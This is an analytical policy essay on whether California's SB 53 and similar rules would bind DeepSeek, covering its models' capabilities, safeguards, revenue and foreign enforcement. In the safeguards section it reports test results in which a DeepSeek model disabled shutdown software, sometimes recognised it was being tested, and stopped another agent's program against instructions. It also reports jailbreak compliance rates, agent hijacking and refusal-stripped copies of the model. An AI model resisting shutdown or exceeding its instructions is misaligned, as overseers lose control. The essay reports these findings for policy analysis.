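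DeepSeek's own claims had become more modest by then. When it announced R1, DeepSeek (2025) described the model as "on par with OpenAI-o1". In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on V4 Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, the company estimated that it was 3 to 6 months behind the best models in reasoning. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagree by a few months about the size of the gap.

British tests had similar results, and Britain has less of a stake in an American lead. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that V4 Pro did about as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.5, a model five months older. It did worse in a simulated attack on a corporate network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older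 and not the best model of its time. The institute treated this as weaker evidence because it had few such exercises and because a model may stall from poor planning as well as from a lack of hacking skill.

By the summer, V4 Pro was no longer the best open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that Z.ai's June model probably was, and rated it level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, so it too would have been below California's $500 million threshold. At least two developers therefore had low revenue and models within a year of the frontier, which weakens the defence that DeepSeek was an isolated case.

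A model can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Three months later, it and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Yet *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, was only 6 to 7 months behind.

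CAISI's eight-month figure does not apply to several newer models that DeepSeek has released. In July 2026 DeepSeek post-trained V4-Flash again, meaning it gave the model further training after its initial pass through the text data, without changing its size or design. According to DeepSeek's own figures in its *Change Log*, the updated model far outperformed April's V4 Pro on agent tasks, in which a model carries out multi-step work with software tools. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, compared with 49 billion for V4 Pro. If those results are accurate, a developer can improve a smaller model enough to overtake its own larger one in three months, without training a new model from the start.

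V4.1-Flash followed in September. It had 552 billion parameters and higher benchmark scores than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Franzen (2026) noted in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that early outside tests supported its claim to be good value more than any claim to be the most capable. The next update, V4.1-Flash-1017, came out on October 17 (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026).

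Most of these tests measure general skill, which is only indirect evidence of danger. One result in the think tank's report is closer to the concerns of the state laws, because it covers a subject that legislators had specifically worried about. R1, the early 2025 model, already scored 38.6 percent on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent, though answering questions about laboratory work is far from making a weapon.

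### Safeguards, and what DeepSeek disclosed

R1's safeguards were poor. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests designed to get past them, and R1 refused none. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found only slight improvement in R1-0528. When tested with a common method of evading safeguards, it complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey an attacker diverting them from the user's task. Unlike compliance with malicious requests, this weakness mainly endangers DeepSeek's users rather than other people.

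Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group with members from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1-Flash-1017 and found it safer than earlier V4 models in several respects. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model still disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The rate fell to 2 percent when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although it had been instructed not to.

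These results bear on loss of human control, one of the catastrophic risks in SB 53, but they come from artificial situations. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. DeepSeek gave the group no money, computing power or special access, so the study was independent.

DeepSeek publishes a lot about how it builds its models. *DeepSeek-V4* details the design, the amount of training text, the training methods and the benchmark results, but its table of contents lists no section on testing for dangerous capabilities. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes another gap, that the company's account of V3's training data doesn't distinguish between data it collected from the web and data it took from existing datasets.

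A document like the V4 report would have supplied most of the basic facts that SB 53 requires from smaller developers, but not the safety framework or risk assessments it requires from large ones.

In late 2026 DeepSeek moved some way towards this without any American law requiring it. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the version of V4 Pro released on August 13. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. Those are good terms, although DeepSeek still chose and paid the assessor. The timing is a greater weakness, because Concordia AI published the assessment on November 26, fifteen weeks after the release, so it could inform users but not affect the decision to release the model. A single assessment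 also doesn't serve the purpose of a safety framework, which is to commit DeepSeek to act if its next model does badly.

Open weights partly make up for missing disclosures, because outsiders can test the models themselves. CAISI tested V4 Pro on rented chips and published its results a week after DeepSeek released the model. In its study of GLM-5.2, CAISI compared the Chinese models with versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had some safeguards switched off. Outsiders cannot make such versions of a closed model. A state regulator could therefore learn a good deal about an exempt open-weight model without its developer's help, though only after release.

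### Adoption and irreversible release

Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, according to NIST. Download counts are a cruder measure than usage figures, because one company may download a model many times, or download it once and serve millions of people. Fangcun reported that V4.1-Flash-1017 was the most-used model in the week after its release on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there, slightly more than the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4 Pro. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most, so its rankings don't represent the whole market.

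By 2026, price was part of the appeal of DeepSeek's models. In September 2025 CAISI had found that an American model matched DeepSeek's best at 35 percent lower cost on average. Eight months later, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor, on five of seven benchmarks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. It becomes harder to track once other developers build on the models. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek as a supplier to federal civilian agencies. Brand and Lambert (2026) wrote in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that it was unclear how the order would apply to modified versions of DeepSeek's models or to models that others had trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

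These popularity figures matter less for catastrophic misuse, because a single group with one copy could be enough to cause it. It matters more that DeepSeek cannot take the copy back. DeepSeek offers V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. The only protection left in the released model is its training to refuse harmful requests, and users with the weights can often undo that.

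InternetUA's *Недоліки відкритості. Дослідники виявили проблеми з безпекою нової моделі DeepSeek* (2026) reports that an American startup released a version of V4.1-Flash-1017 with weakened restrictions on October 24, seven days after DeepSeek published the original. Prime Intellect, which runs open-weight models for customers, disclosed in its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* that an intruder had replaced its copy of V4.1-Flash with a public version whose refusals someone had removed. The incident allowed an unusually clean comparison of the two versions. The original refused about nine in ten harmful test requests and the altered copy refused almost none, yet they scored the same on two capability tests.

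DeepSeek's improved refusals therefore protect against careless or casual users, who will mostly use the model as released, but do little against someone willing to look for an altered copy. The state laws are mainly about people that determined. Neither stricter refusal training at DeepSeek nor a law that only required the company to describe that training would have solved the problem.

### Does a model behind the frontier add risk?

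One objection is that an attacker gains little from a model eight months behind the best available. DeepSeek also competes with other open-weight models, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was better at hacking than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. If DeepSeek had released nothing in 2026, anyone who wanted to use a capable model without supervision could have used Z.ai's. On this view, legislators should worry about the first model to reach a dangerous level and can ignore those that follow.

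This argument is persuasive about DeepSeek's individual contribution, but much less persuasive as a defence of the exemption. A threshold applies to a whole class of developers, and California's revenue test would have treated Z.ai the same as DeepSeek. If each exempt company's model is harmless only because another exempt company has released something similar, the class as a whole may still add a good deal of risk.

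The objection also assumes that attackers can use the best model. A weaker model that complies can be more useful to them than a stronger one that usually refuses and whose developer keeps records. The 8 percent figure in CAISI's comparison shows that American safeguards sometimes fail, so a patient attacker might get some help from a closed model, but the developer may notice the repeated attempts and close the account. An attacker who runs V4 Pro privately has no account to close, and UK AISI's testers found that the model's refusals hardly hindered them.

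Cost can have a similar effect. UK AISI estimated that one full run of its network exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so $1,000 buys 11 runs of one and about 840 of the other. Suppose that Opus 4.5 succeeds at some attack in 10 percent of runs. Its chance of at least one success is then:

1 − 0.9^11 ≈ 69 percent

V4 Pro would reach the same 69 percent with a success rate of about 0.14 percent per run. These success rates are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. A defended company might notice the first failed attempt, whereas UK AISI's exercise had no active defenders. More attempts also don't help if the model cannot do one of the steps at all, and V4 Pro stalled partway through. The advantage of a cheap model is therefore greatest for attacks that are simple enough to succeed sometimes and that an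 attacker can repeat against many targets.

A better argument for those who discount the risk is that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. While a capability exists only in closed models, defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get it without safeguards. UK AISI calls this "preparation time" and found that it was shrinking. Open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in cyber capability for most of 2025, and GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind. Whether that is enough time depends on the threat. A software company can repair a flaw in weeks, but a hospital may run old equipment for years. UK AISI measured only cyber capability, so its figures don't show how long defenders would have to prepare for a biological threat.

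A lag also doesn't make a model safe. If helping to build a weapon takes a certain level of skill, an open-weight model becomes dangerous once it passes that level, however much better closed models are by then. In early 2025 R1 was roughly level with o1, so its exemption probably added little risk unless o1 was already near such a level. The same exemption would add more risk in 2026 or 2027, because models six months behind the frontier are much more capable than R1 was.

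### Evidence of actual harm

None of this is evidence that a DeepSeek model has caused a catastrophe. The hijacked agents in CAISI's study sent phishing emails and stole passwords inside a simulation, UK AISI attacked a network built for the purpose, and Fangcun's model switched off software in a test. The Prime Intellect incident was real, and the company advised customers who had relied on the model's refusals to check their outputs from those two days. That incident is evidence that a safeguard was lost, but not that harm followed.

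This is reassuring only to the extent that someone would be likely to notice. A disaster large enough to meet SB 53's definition would be hard to miss, but investigators might never learn that the people responsible had used an AI model, or which one. Closed developers can search their own records for misuse, but DeepSeek cannot do this for copies that other people run, so SB 53's incident reports would not have provided the missing information.

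## DeepSeek's growth in 2026 and the delay built into revenue tests

For its first three years DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer's money. By the spring of 2026 other Chinese companies were hiring away its researchers. According to Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), an account of the company's fundraising, the V4 technical report marked 10 of its nearly 300 authors as having left. Daya Guo, a core researcher on R1, had resigned in March. DeepSeek's employees held stock options, but without outside investors the options had no market price that staff could weigh against a competitor's offer. A funding round would set that price. DeepSeek also wanted to build its own data centres, which High-Flyer would have struggled to pay for alone.

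The first round closed on June 16, 2026. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) put it at more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, and valued the company at more than $50 billion. Huxiu's breakdown by investor adds up to 51 billion yuan. Liang Wenfeng contributed the most, about 20 billion. Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. Only about $4.6 billion of the total therefore came from outsiders.

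The second round was twice as large. Bloomberg reported on October 22 that DeepSeek had raised about 100 billion yuan, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) gives the total in dollars, citing the Wall Street Journal. DeepSeek had not published details a month later, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* identifies Tencent, CATL, China Mobile and others as investors from updated company registration records. The two rounds raised roughly $22 billion in total. At V3's efficiency, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million, less than 1 percent of that amount.

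The evidence on staff numbers is weaker. Liang said in early 2025 that he had a team of 160, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*. On June 25, 2026, DeepSeek announced that it wanted to at least double the size of every department, and on September 7 the head of a new team advertised 150 engineering jobs. Both announcements came from the company, so its hiring plans are well established, but neither included its headcount at the time.

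The usual figure for DeepSeek's headcount is about 300. It appeared on September 9 on the Chinese financial site JRJ, in a story that relied on a WeChat account and gave no source for the number. A day earlier, Yicai had written that DeepSeek had disclosed no headcount more recent than the 160. The length of V4's author list makes 300 believable, but the September figure may include people who joined after the June announcement. If so, doubling the June headcount would have produced fewer than 600 staff. In late October, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) cited another outlet's unnamed sources as saying that the team was still expanding rapidly.

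A staff of 300 is over the EU's limit for a small or medium-sized firm, but that test has a delay too, because a firm loses the status only after exceeding the limits for two consecutive accounting periods.

### V4's training compute

DeepSeek could now afford a much larger training run, but the models it released in 2026 were still well below California's compute threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* gives V4 Pro 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, so the standard formula gives:

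6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2% |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 10% |
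| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% | 4% |

The 9.7 × 10^24 estimate for V4 Pro is 3 percent below the EU threshold, but the formula is too rough to show whether the model is really below it. The formula also covers only the initial pass through the training text and leaves out the computing used in later steps. After that pass, DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate specialist versions of the model for mathematics, coding, agent work and other fields. It then distilled more than ten of its own specialists into the final model. The final model wrote answers, the specialists processed the same text, and training pushed the final model's predictions towards theirs.

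The formula also leaves out some of the computing used to relate tokens to each other, as it did for V3, and any computing that DeepSeek had to repeat. When V4's training became unstable, as it sometimes did, an automatic system returned to a slightly earlier point and resumed with a more stable method. Ball and Ramakrishnan had asked whether a regulator should count a restarted run twice. The answer would make no difference for most models, but it could for V4 Pro because its training compute is so close to 10^25 operations.

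If the later stages took 10 to 20 percent of the total, the range that industry observers gave in mid-2025, V4 Pro's total training compute was between 1.08 × 10^25 and 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP. The model therefore probably crossed the EU threshold, if those stages count toward it. The total would exceed 10^26 only if the omitted work took more than nine times as much compute as the initial training, and nothing in the technical report suggests work on that scale.

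The table's estimate for V4.1-Flash also assumes that training uses 16 billion parameters per token. The model uses that many when generating text, but 8 billion for most of a user's prompt, which passes through only the first half of the network. Training presumably requires both halves because the model has to predict the next token throughout the text. Using 8 billion would halve the estimate.

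DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash, before the later stages of training, matches V4 Pro's base version in knowledge, reasoning and coding. If so, the company needed less than half as much computing for initial training to reach the same level five months later. Some of the computing may have moved to the later stages, a shift the formula would not capture. DeepSeek's September announcement credits the model's results partly to larger-scale reinforcement learning.

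The same announcement describes V4.1-Flash as the smallest model in a new family and mentions a V4.1-Pro still to come. If V4.1-Pro trains on the same 45 trillion tokens, it will pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations once it has more than 37 billion active parameters, the number V3 had. To pass the American threshold of 10^26, it would need more than 370 billion, over seven times as many as V4 Pro. DeepSeek's next flagship could easily be above the European threshold and still far below the American one.

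Chips are probably a tighter limit than money. According to Huxiu, DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, but Huawei could supply only about 16,000 at first. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 81 million chip hours at V3's efficiency. If each Huawei chip did as much useful work per hour as an H800 did for V3, which is only a guess, the run would take about seven months on 16,000 chips and about three weeks on 160,000.

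### Three reports about revenue

In mid-July 2026, Zhang's *报道：DeepSeek开始筹备上市，年度经常性收入达4亿至5亿美元* relayed a report that DeepSeek's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $400 million to $500 million. The report cited three people with knowledge of the company. In late August, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* cited two people for actual revenue of $70.7 million from January to July. That was roughly ten times the revenue for all of 2025, which implies a 2025 total of about $7 million.

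The third report came on September 24. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* put the run rate at $1 billion, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier, citing two people with direct knowledge. According to Zhang's *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*, Liang gave the figure at a meeting with investors. He was in a position to know, but he was also raising money at the time. DeepSeek has not published accounts, though a prospectus for its planned Shanghai listing should eventually show whether the figure is right.

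The July and August reports can both be right if DeepSeek's revenue was growing extremely fast. A run rate of $400 million to $500 million means $33 million to $42 million a month, so two such months would bring in about as much as DeepSeek reportedly earned in seven. If revenue doubled every month from January and totaled $70.7 million by the end of July, DeepSeek would have earned $0.56 million in January, almost exactly its average month in 2025, and $35.6 million in July, a run rate of about $430 million. Growth was surely less regular than that, and someone may instead have calculated the run rate from an unusually good week.

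The later jump to $1 billion may have come entirely from higher prices, with no growth in use. DeepSeek raised its prices in August to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their previous level, while the run rate rose to between 2 and 2.5 times its July level. Liang told investors that the price increase had not driven customers away. This is a weakness of a revenue test, because a company's legal status could depend on what it chose to charge. DeepSeek's chatbot had 129 million monthly users in June 2026 but earned nothing, because it is free and carries no advertising. Almost all of the revenue came from developers paying for access to the models.

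### When DeepSeek would count as large

SB 53's revenue test uses gross revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a run rate has no legal effect until it produces enough actual sales within a calendar year. The table adds three scenarios for August to December to the $70.7 million for January to July. It counts only DeepSeek's own revenue and assumes that DeepSeek also crosses the compute threshold, since the dates apply only if it does.

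| August to December 2026 | Revenue in 2026 | Large frontier developer from |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate of $450 million in August, then $1 billion | $441 million | January 1, 2028 |
| Run rate of $1 billion for all five months | $487 million | January 1, 2028 |
| $450 million in August, $1 billion in September, then $1.5 billion | $567 million | January 1, 2027 |

The 2028 dates assume that DeepSeek keeps its $1 billion run rate through 2027. If August and September match the third row's figures, DeepSeek's run rate would need to average about $1.23 billion from October to December for it to qualify a year earlier. That is quite possible for a company growing this fast, though prices also fell with V4.1-Flash.

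The earliest DeepSeek could meet the revenue test on its own revenue is therefore January 1, 2027, 711 days after it released R1. If sales stayed at $1 billion a year, the gap would be 1,076 days, or nearly three years. The revenue test explains only part of either gap, because SB 53 took effect 346 days after the release.

DeepSeek could reach the revenue threshold sooner if High-Flyer's revenue counts toward it. Huxiu reports that Liang still holds more than 75 percent of DeepSeek after both rounds and describes High-Flyer as his fund. If he controls both companies, SB 53 adds their revenue together. High-Flyer would then need 2026 revenue of only $59 million in the table's first row, or $13 million in the second, to bring the total to $500 million. A large hedge fund manager could earn either amount in an ordinary year, so January 2027 is the more likely date if affiliates count. Including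 High-Flyer could also have made DeepSeek a large developer on the day SB 53 took effect, but High-Flyer would have needed about $493 million of revenue in 2025.

The delay depends heavily on the time of year. Suppose a company's run rate jumps from almost nothing to $1 billion and stays there:

revenue in the first year = $1 billion × fraction of the year remaining

A company that makes the jump shortly before July 1 earns just over $500 million by the end of December and counts as large six months after the jump. A company that makes it shortly after July 1 falls just short of $500 million that year and doesn't count as large until 18 months after the jump. DeepSeek's reported jump came between mid-July and late September, when the wait is long.

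### Is the delay a flaw?

Defenders of the revenue test could reasonably call this history a success. In 2025 DeepSeek had about $7 million in revenue and perhaps 200 staff, and it would have faced the heavier duties only once it had substantial sales. This would give a startup time to find customers before it had to hire compliance staff. DeepSeek also seems to be doing some of this work voluntarily. On December 4, 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported that the company had published a risk-management framework that sets conditions for future releases and restricts when it will open a model's weights. The framework came out four weeks before the earliest date in the table.

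But the exemption is supposed to last only while a company cannot easily afford to comply, and DeepSeek's revenue was a late sign that it could. DeepSeek had billions of dollars in the bank by June 2026, more than six months and possibly eighteen months before the revenue test could have applied to it on its own sales. Before that, it had High-Flyer's backing. Investors pay for what they expect a company to earn, so a promising AI lab will often be rich well before it has high revenue.

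The other objection is that a company can release models before its exemption ends. DeepSeek lists 11 more model releases between R1 and the end of October 2026, including V4 and V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek cannot recall the copies of R1 that people have downloaded, so an exemption that ends two years after R1's release in effect exempts that model permanently.

Growth alone would not bring DeepSeek's models over the compute threshold. V4.1-Flash used less compute in its initial training than V4 Pro, so DeepSeek could become a very large company by revenue and still have none of the duties in SB 53. The delay in the revenue test would matter most if DeepSeek trained a model above 10^26 operations in 2027 after falling slightly short of $500 million in 2026. It would then have only the basic duties for a whole year, despite having raised more than $20 billion and built models much more capable than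 R1. Counting High-Flyer's income would probably prevent that, but a company with outside funding and no rich affiliate could still go a year with only those duties.

### Other labs like DeepSeek

A legislator might accept the delay in exchange for a simple rule if DeepSeek were the only company of its kind, but other Chinese labs have come close to its results. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models in government tests of hacking skill, but in its technical report on V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek treats K3 as one of the top open models and rates the two as comparable in reasoning. According to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), DeepSeek claimed to beat both K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on several tests of agent work and cybersecurity. A developer picks the tests it advertises, so this claim is better evidence that the three labs are close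 competitors than that DeepSeek leads.

Two other Chinese labs show the same rapid revenue growth. Zhang's September article puts Z.ai's annual run rate at $1.8 billion, although the company earned $105 million in 2025. MiniMax's run rate rose from $150 million in February 2026 to $800 million in August. Three months at Z.ai's new rate would bring in $450 million, so it will almost certainly pass $500 million for 2026. MiniMax would finish at about $510 million if its revenue grew by a steady percentage each month until August and then levelled off. Both would therefore meet the revenue condition on January 1, 2027, while DeepSeek, based on its own sales alone, might not.

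DeepSeek may be slower to meet a revenue test because it has put less effort into selling. Liang told investors that raising revenue was not a priority, and the company uses more than 70 percent of its computing power to train new models. A revenue test will tend to cover a lab that concentrates on customers sooner than one that concentrates on research, even if the research lab has stronger models.

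These labs are not independent cases, because they are all Chinese, learn from each other's published work, and compete partly by releasing weights and charging low prices. They are good evidence that DeepSeek's combination of low revenue and strong models was not a fluke within China, but much weaker evidence about the American and European startups the exemption was meant to protect. Those startups pay different prices for chips and staff and raise money from different investors.

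## Whether Western rules could bind a Chinese developer of open-weight models

Whether Western rules could bind DeepSeek, which has its headquarters in Hangzhou, involves three separate questions: whether the text of a law covers a foreign developer, whether anyone could enforce it, and whether the developer would comply anyway to keep its customers. If a Chinese company will follow Chinese orders and ignore Californian ones, it makes no difference whether California's law exempts small developers, but this objection to using DeepSeek as a test case treats these three questions as one.

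It also treats Chinese control of the company as the main danger. CNAS (2026) distinguishes the Chinese Communist Party's direct use of AI systems from the spread of those systems through open weights and low prices, which it thinks creates risks "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". For example, a criminal can download and use DeepSeek's weights without help from the Chinese government.

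### The text of the three laws

Of the Western rules, the EU's AI Act is the clearest about foreign companies. It applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and its preamble lists direct downloads as one way of doing so. A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, but developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. V4 Pro is close enough to the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk that whether EU rules bind DeepSeek is already a practical question. V3 and R1 were well below the threshold, and because DeepSeek released them before August 2025, the Act's ordinary duties for general-purpose models won't apply to them until August 2027.

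SB 53 has no clause about territory. The final text on GovBuddy defines a frontier developer as any "person" who has trained a large enough model, and deploying a model includes making it available to others for "modification" and "copying", which describes an open-weight release well. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) write in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that developers must publish information when they release a model "in California". The Act does not state that limit, but the reading is sensible because California courts presume that a state statute does not govern conduct entirely outside the state unless the legislature makes clear that it does.

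That presumption probably wouldn't help a developer that sells access to Californians. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. Requiring a company to publish a safety framework when it offers a model in California looks similar, but requiring it to give staff in Hangzhou an anonymous reporting channel is harder to defend.

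The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act addressed the problem directly by covering models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The 2026 amendment adopted California's definitions, so the argument about selling a model within the state applies equally in New York. The question is hypothetical in both states for now, since no known DeepSeek model comes near the threshold of 10^26 operations.

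### Fines and courts

Singer and Phillips-Robins call California and the federal government the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers, and note that many of the largest AI companies are based in California. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, so California lacks that advantage over it. Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's fines, and a court would first need jurisdiction over DeepSeek, which generally means showing that the company aimed its business at the state. Paying customers in California would be good evidence of that, while model weights that anyone in the world can download from a public website would be weaker evidence.

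If DeepSeek ignored the lawsuit, California could win by default and then struggle to collect. Courts rarely enforce another country's fines, so the state would have to find money or property of DeepSeek's that U.S. courts could reach. With fines capped at $1 million per violation, the search might not be worth the effort. New York would have the same difficulty collecting its larger fines.

The European Commission has stronger tools, and it has been able to enforce the duties on the most capable models since August 2, 2026. It can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies until turnover reaches €500 million, so a small company can face a much larger fine relative to its turnover than a big one. DeepSeek's reported revenue for all of 2025 was about $7 million, less than half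 of that limit. Collecting a fine in China would be no easier for the Commission than for California, but the Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. That would work against DeepSeek's chatbot and paid service, but would not remove the copies of V4 Pro that Europeans already have.

### What DeepSeek did when regulators objected

Privacy regulators have already tested whether DeepSeek will comply with foreign law, with opposite results in Italy and South Korea.

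Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30, 2025, ten days after R1's release, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

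In South Korea, DeepSeek agreed in February 2025 to suspend new downloads of its app after the privacy regulator raised concerns. The company acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, appointed a local representative and revised its privacy policy. New downloads resumed in April.

The Korean case shows that DeepSeek will change some of its practices to keep a market. But both regulators were dealing with an app that collected personal data, and they could easily apply pressure through app stores. Neither action stopped people from downloading R1's weights and running them on their own computers, which sends no data to DeepSeek.

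Complying with a safety law might be cheap by comparison. DeepSeek already has a risk-management framework, and adapting it for California would probably take a few lawyers some weeks. A conflict with Chinese law would be a bigger obstacle. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. This ban could cover evidence that California's Attorney General requested. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to comply with federal or state law, or to protect trade secrets or American national security, but it makes no allowance for foreign law.

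### Bans and proposals in the United States

Most government action on DeepSeek has concerned governments' own use of it. Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices in early February 2025, as did several American states. Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act ten months later, announced New York's ban. In April 2025 a House committee suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*.

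The federal government acted on part of that idea only in 2026. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security order dated July 24 and published on October 20, under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, though they can request exceptions. The order does not cover national security systems. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the department cited data protection and the risk of malware. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which probably includes a fine-tuned copy of V4 Pro.

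Several broader measures were still proposals in late 2026:

- The No Adversarial AI Act would ban all AI models from foreign adversaries from federal IT systems. House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) described it in October as still awaiting passage.
- A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).
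- The Treasury and the White House science office discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported in November that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

Officials have also considered putting Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. Truth on the Market explains that a listing does not stop Americans from downloading a public model, and that export rules generally don't cover freely published software. Z.ai, for example, is on the list, and Americans can still download its models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) therefore overstates the effect of a listing when it describes one as a way to block American access to the labs' technology without a licence. A ban under the president's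 emergency economic powers would conflict with an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

### The House chairmen's report

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their April announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax as developers of concern. The chairmen's case studies were three American users of Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

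A foreign developer may have little involvement in how its model is used. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure based in the United States, and one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A regulator's threat to cut off Alibaba's American sales would therefore not affect Airbnb's assistant.

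The report also describes recent break-ins at some of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over several days in late September and early October. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool built in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. This is more direct evidence of harm than simulated attacks, though the reports don't establish how much the model contributed or whether a different one would have worked as well.

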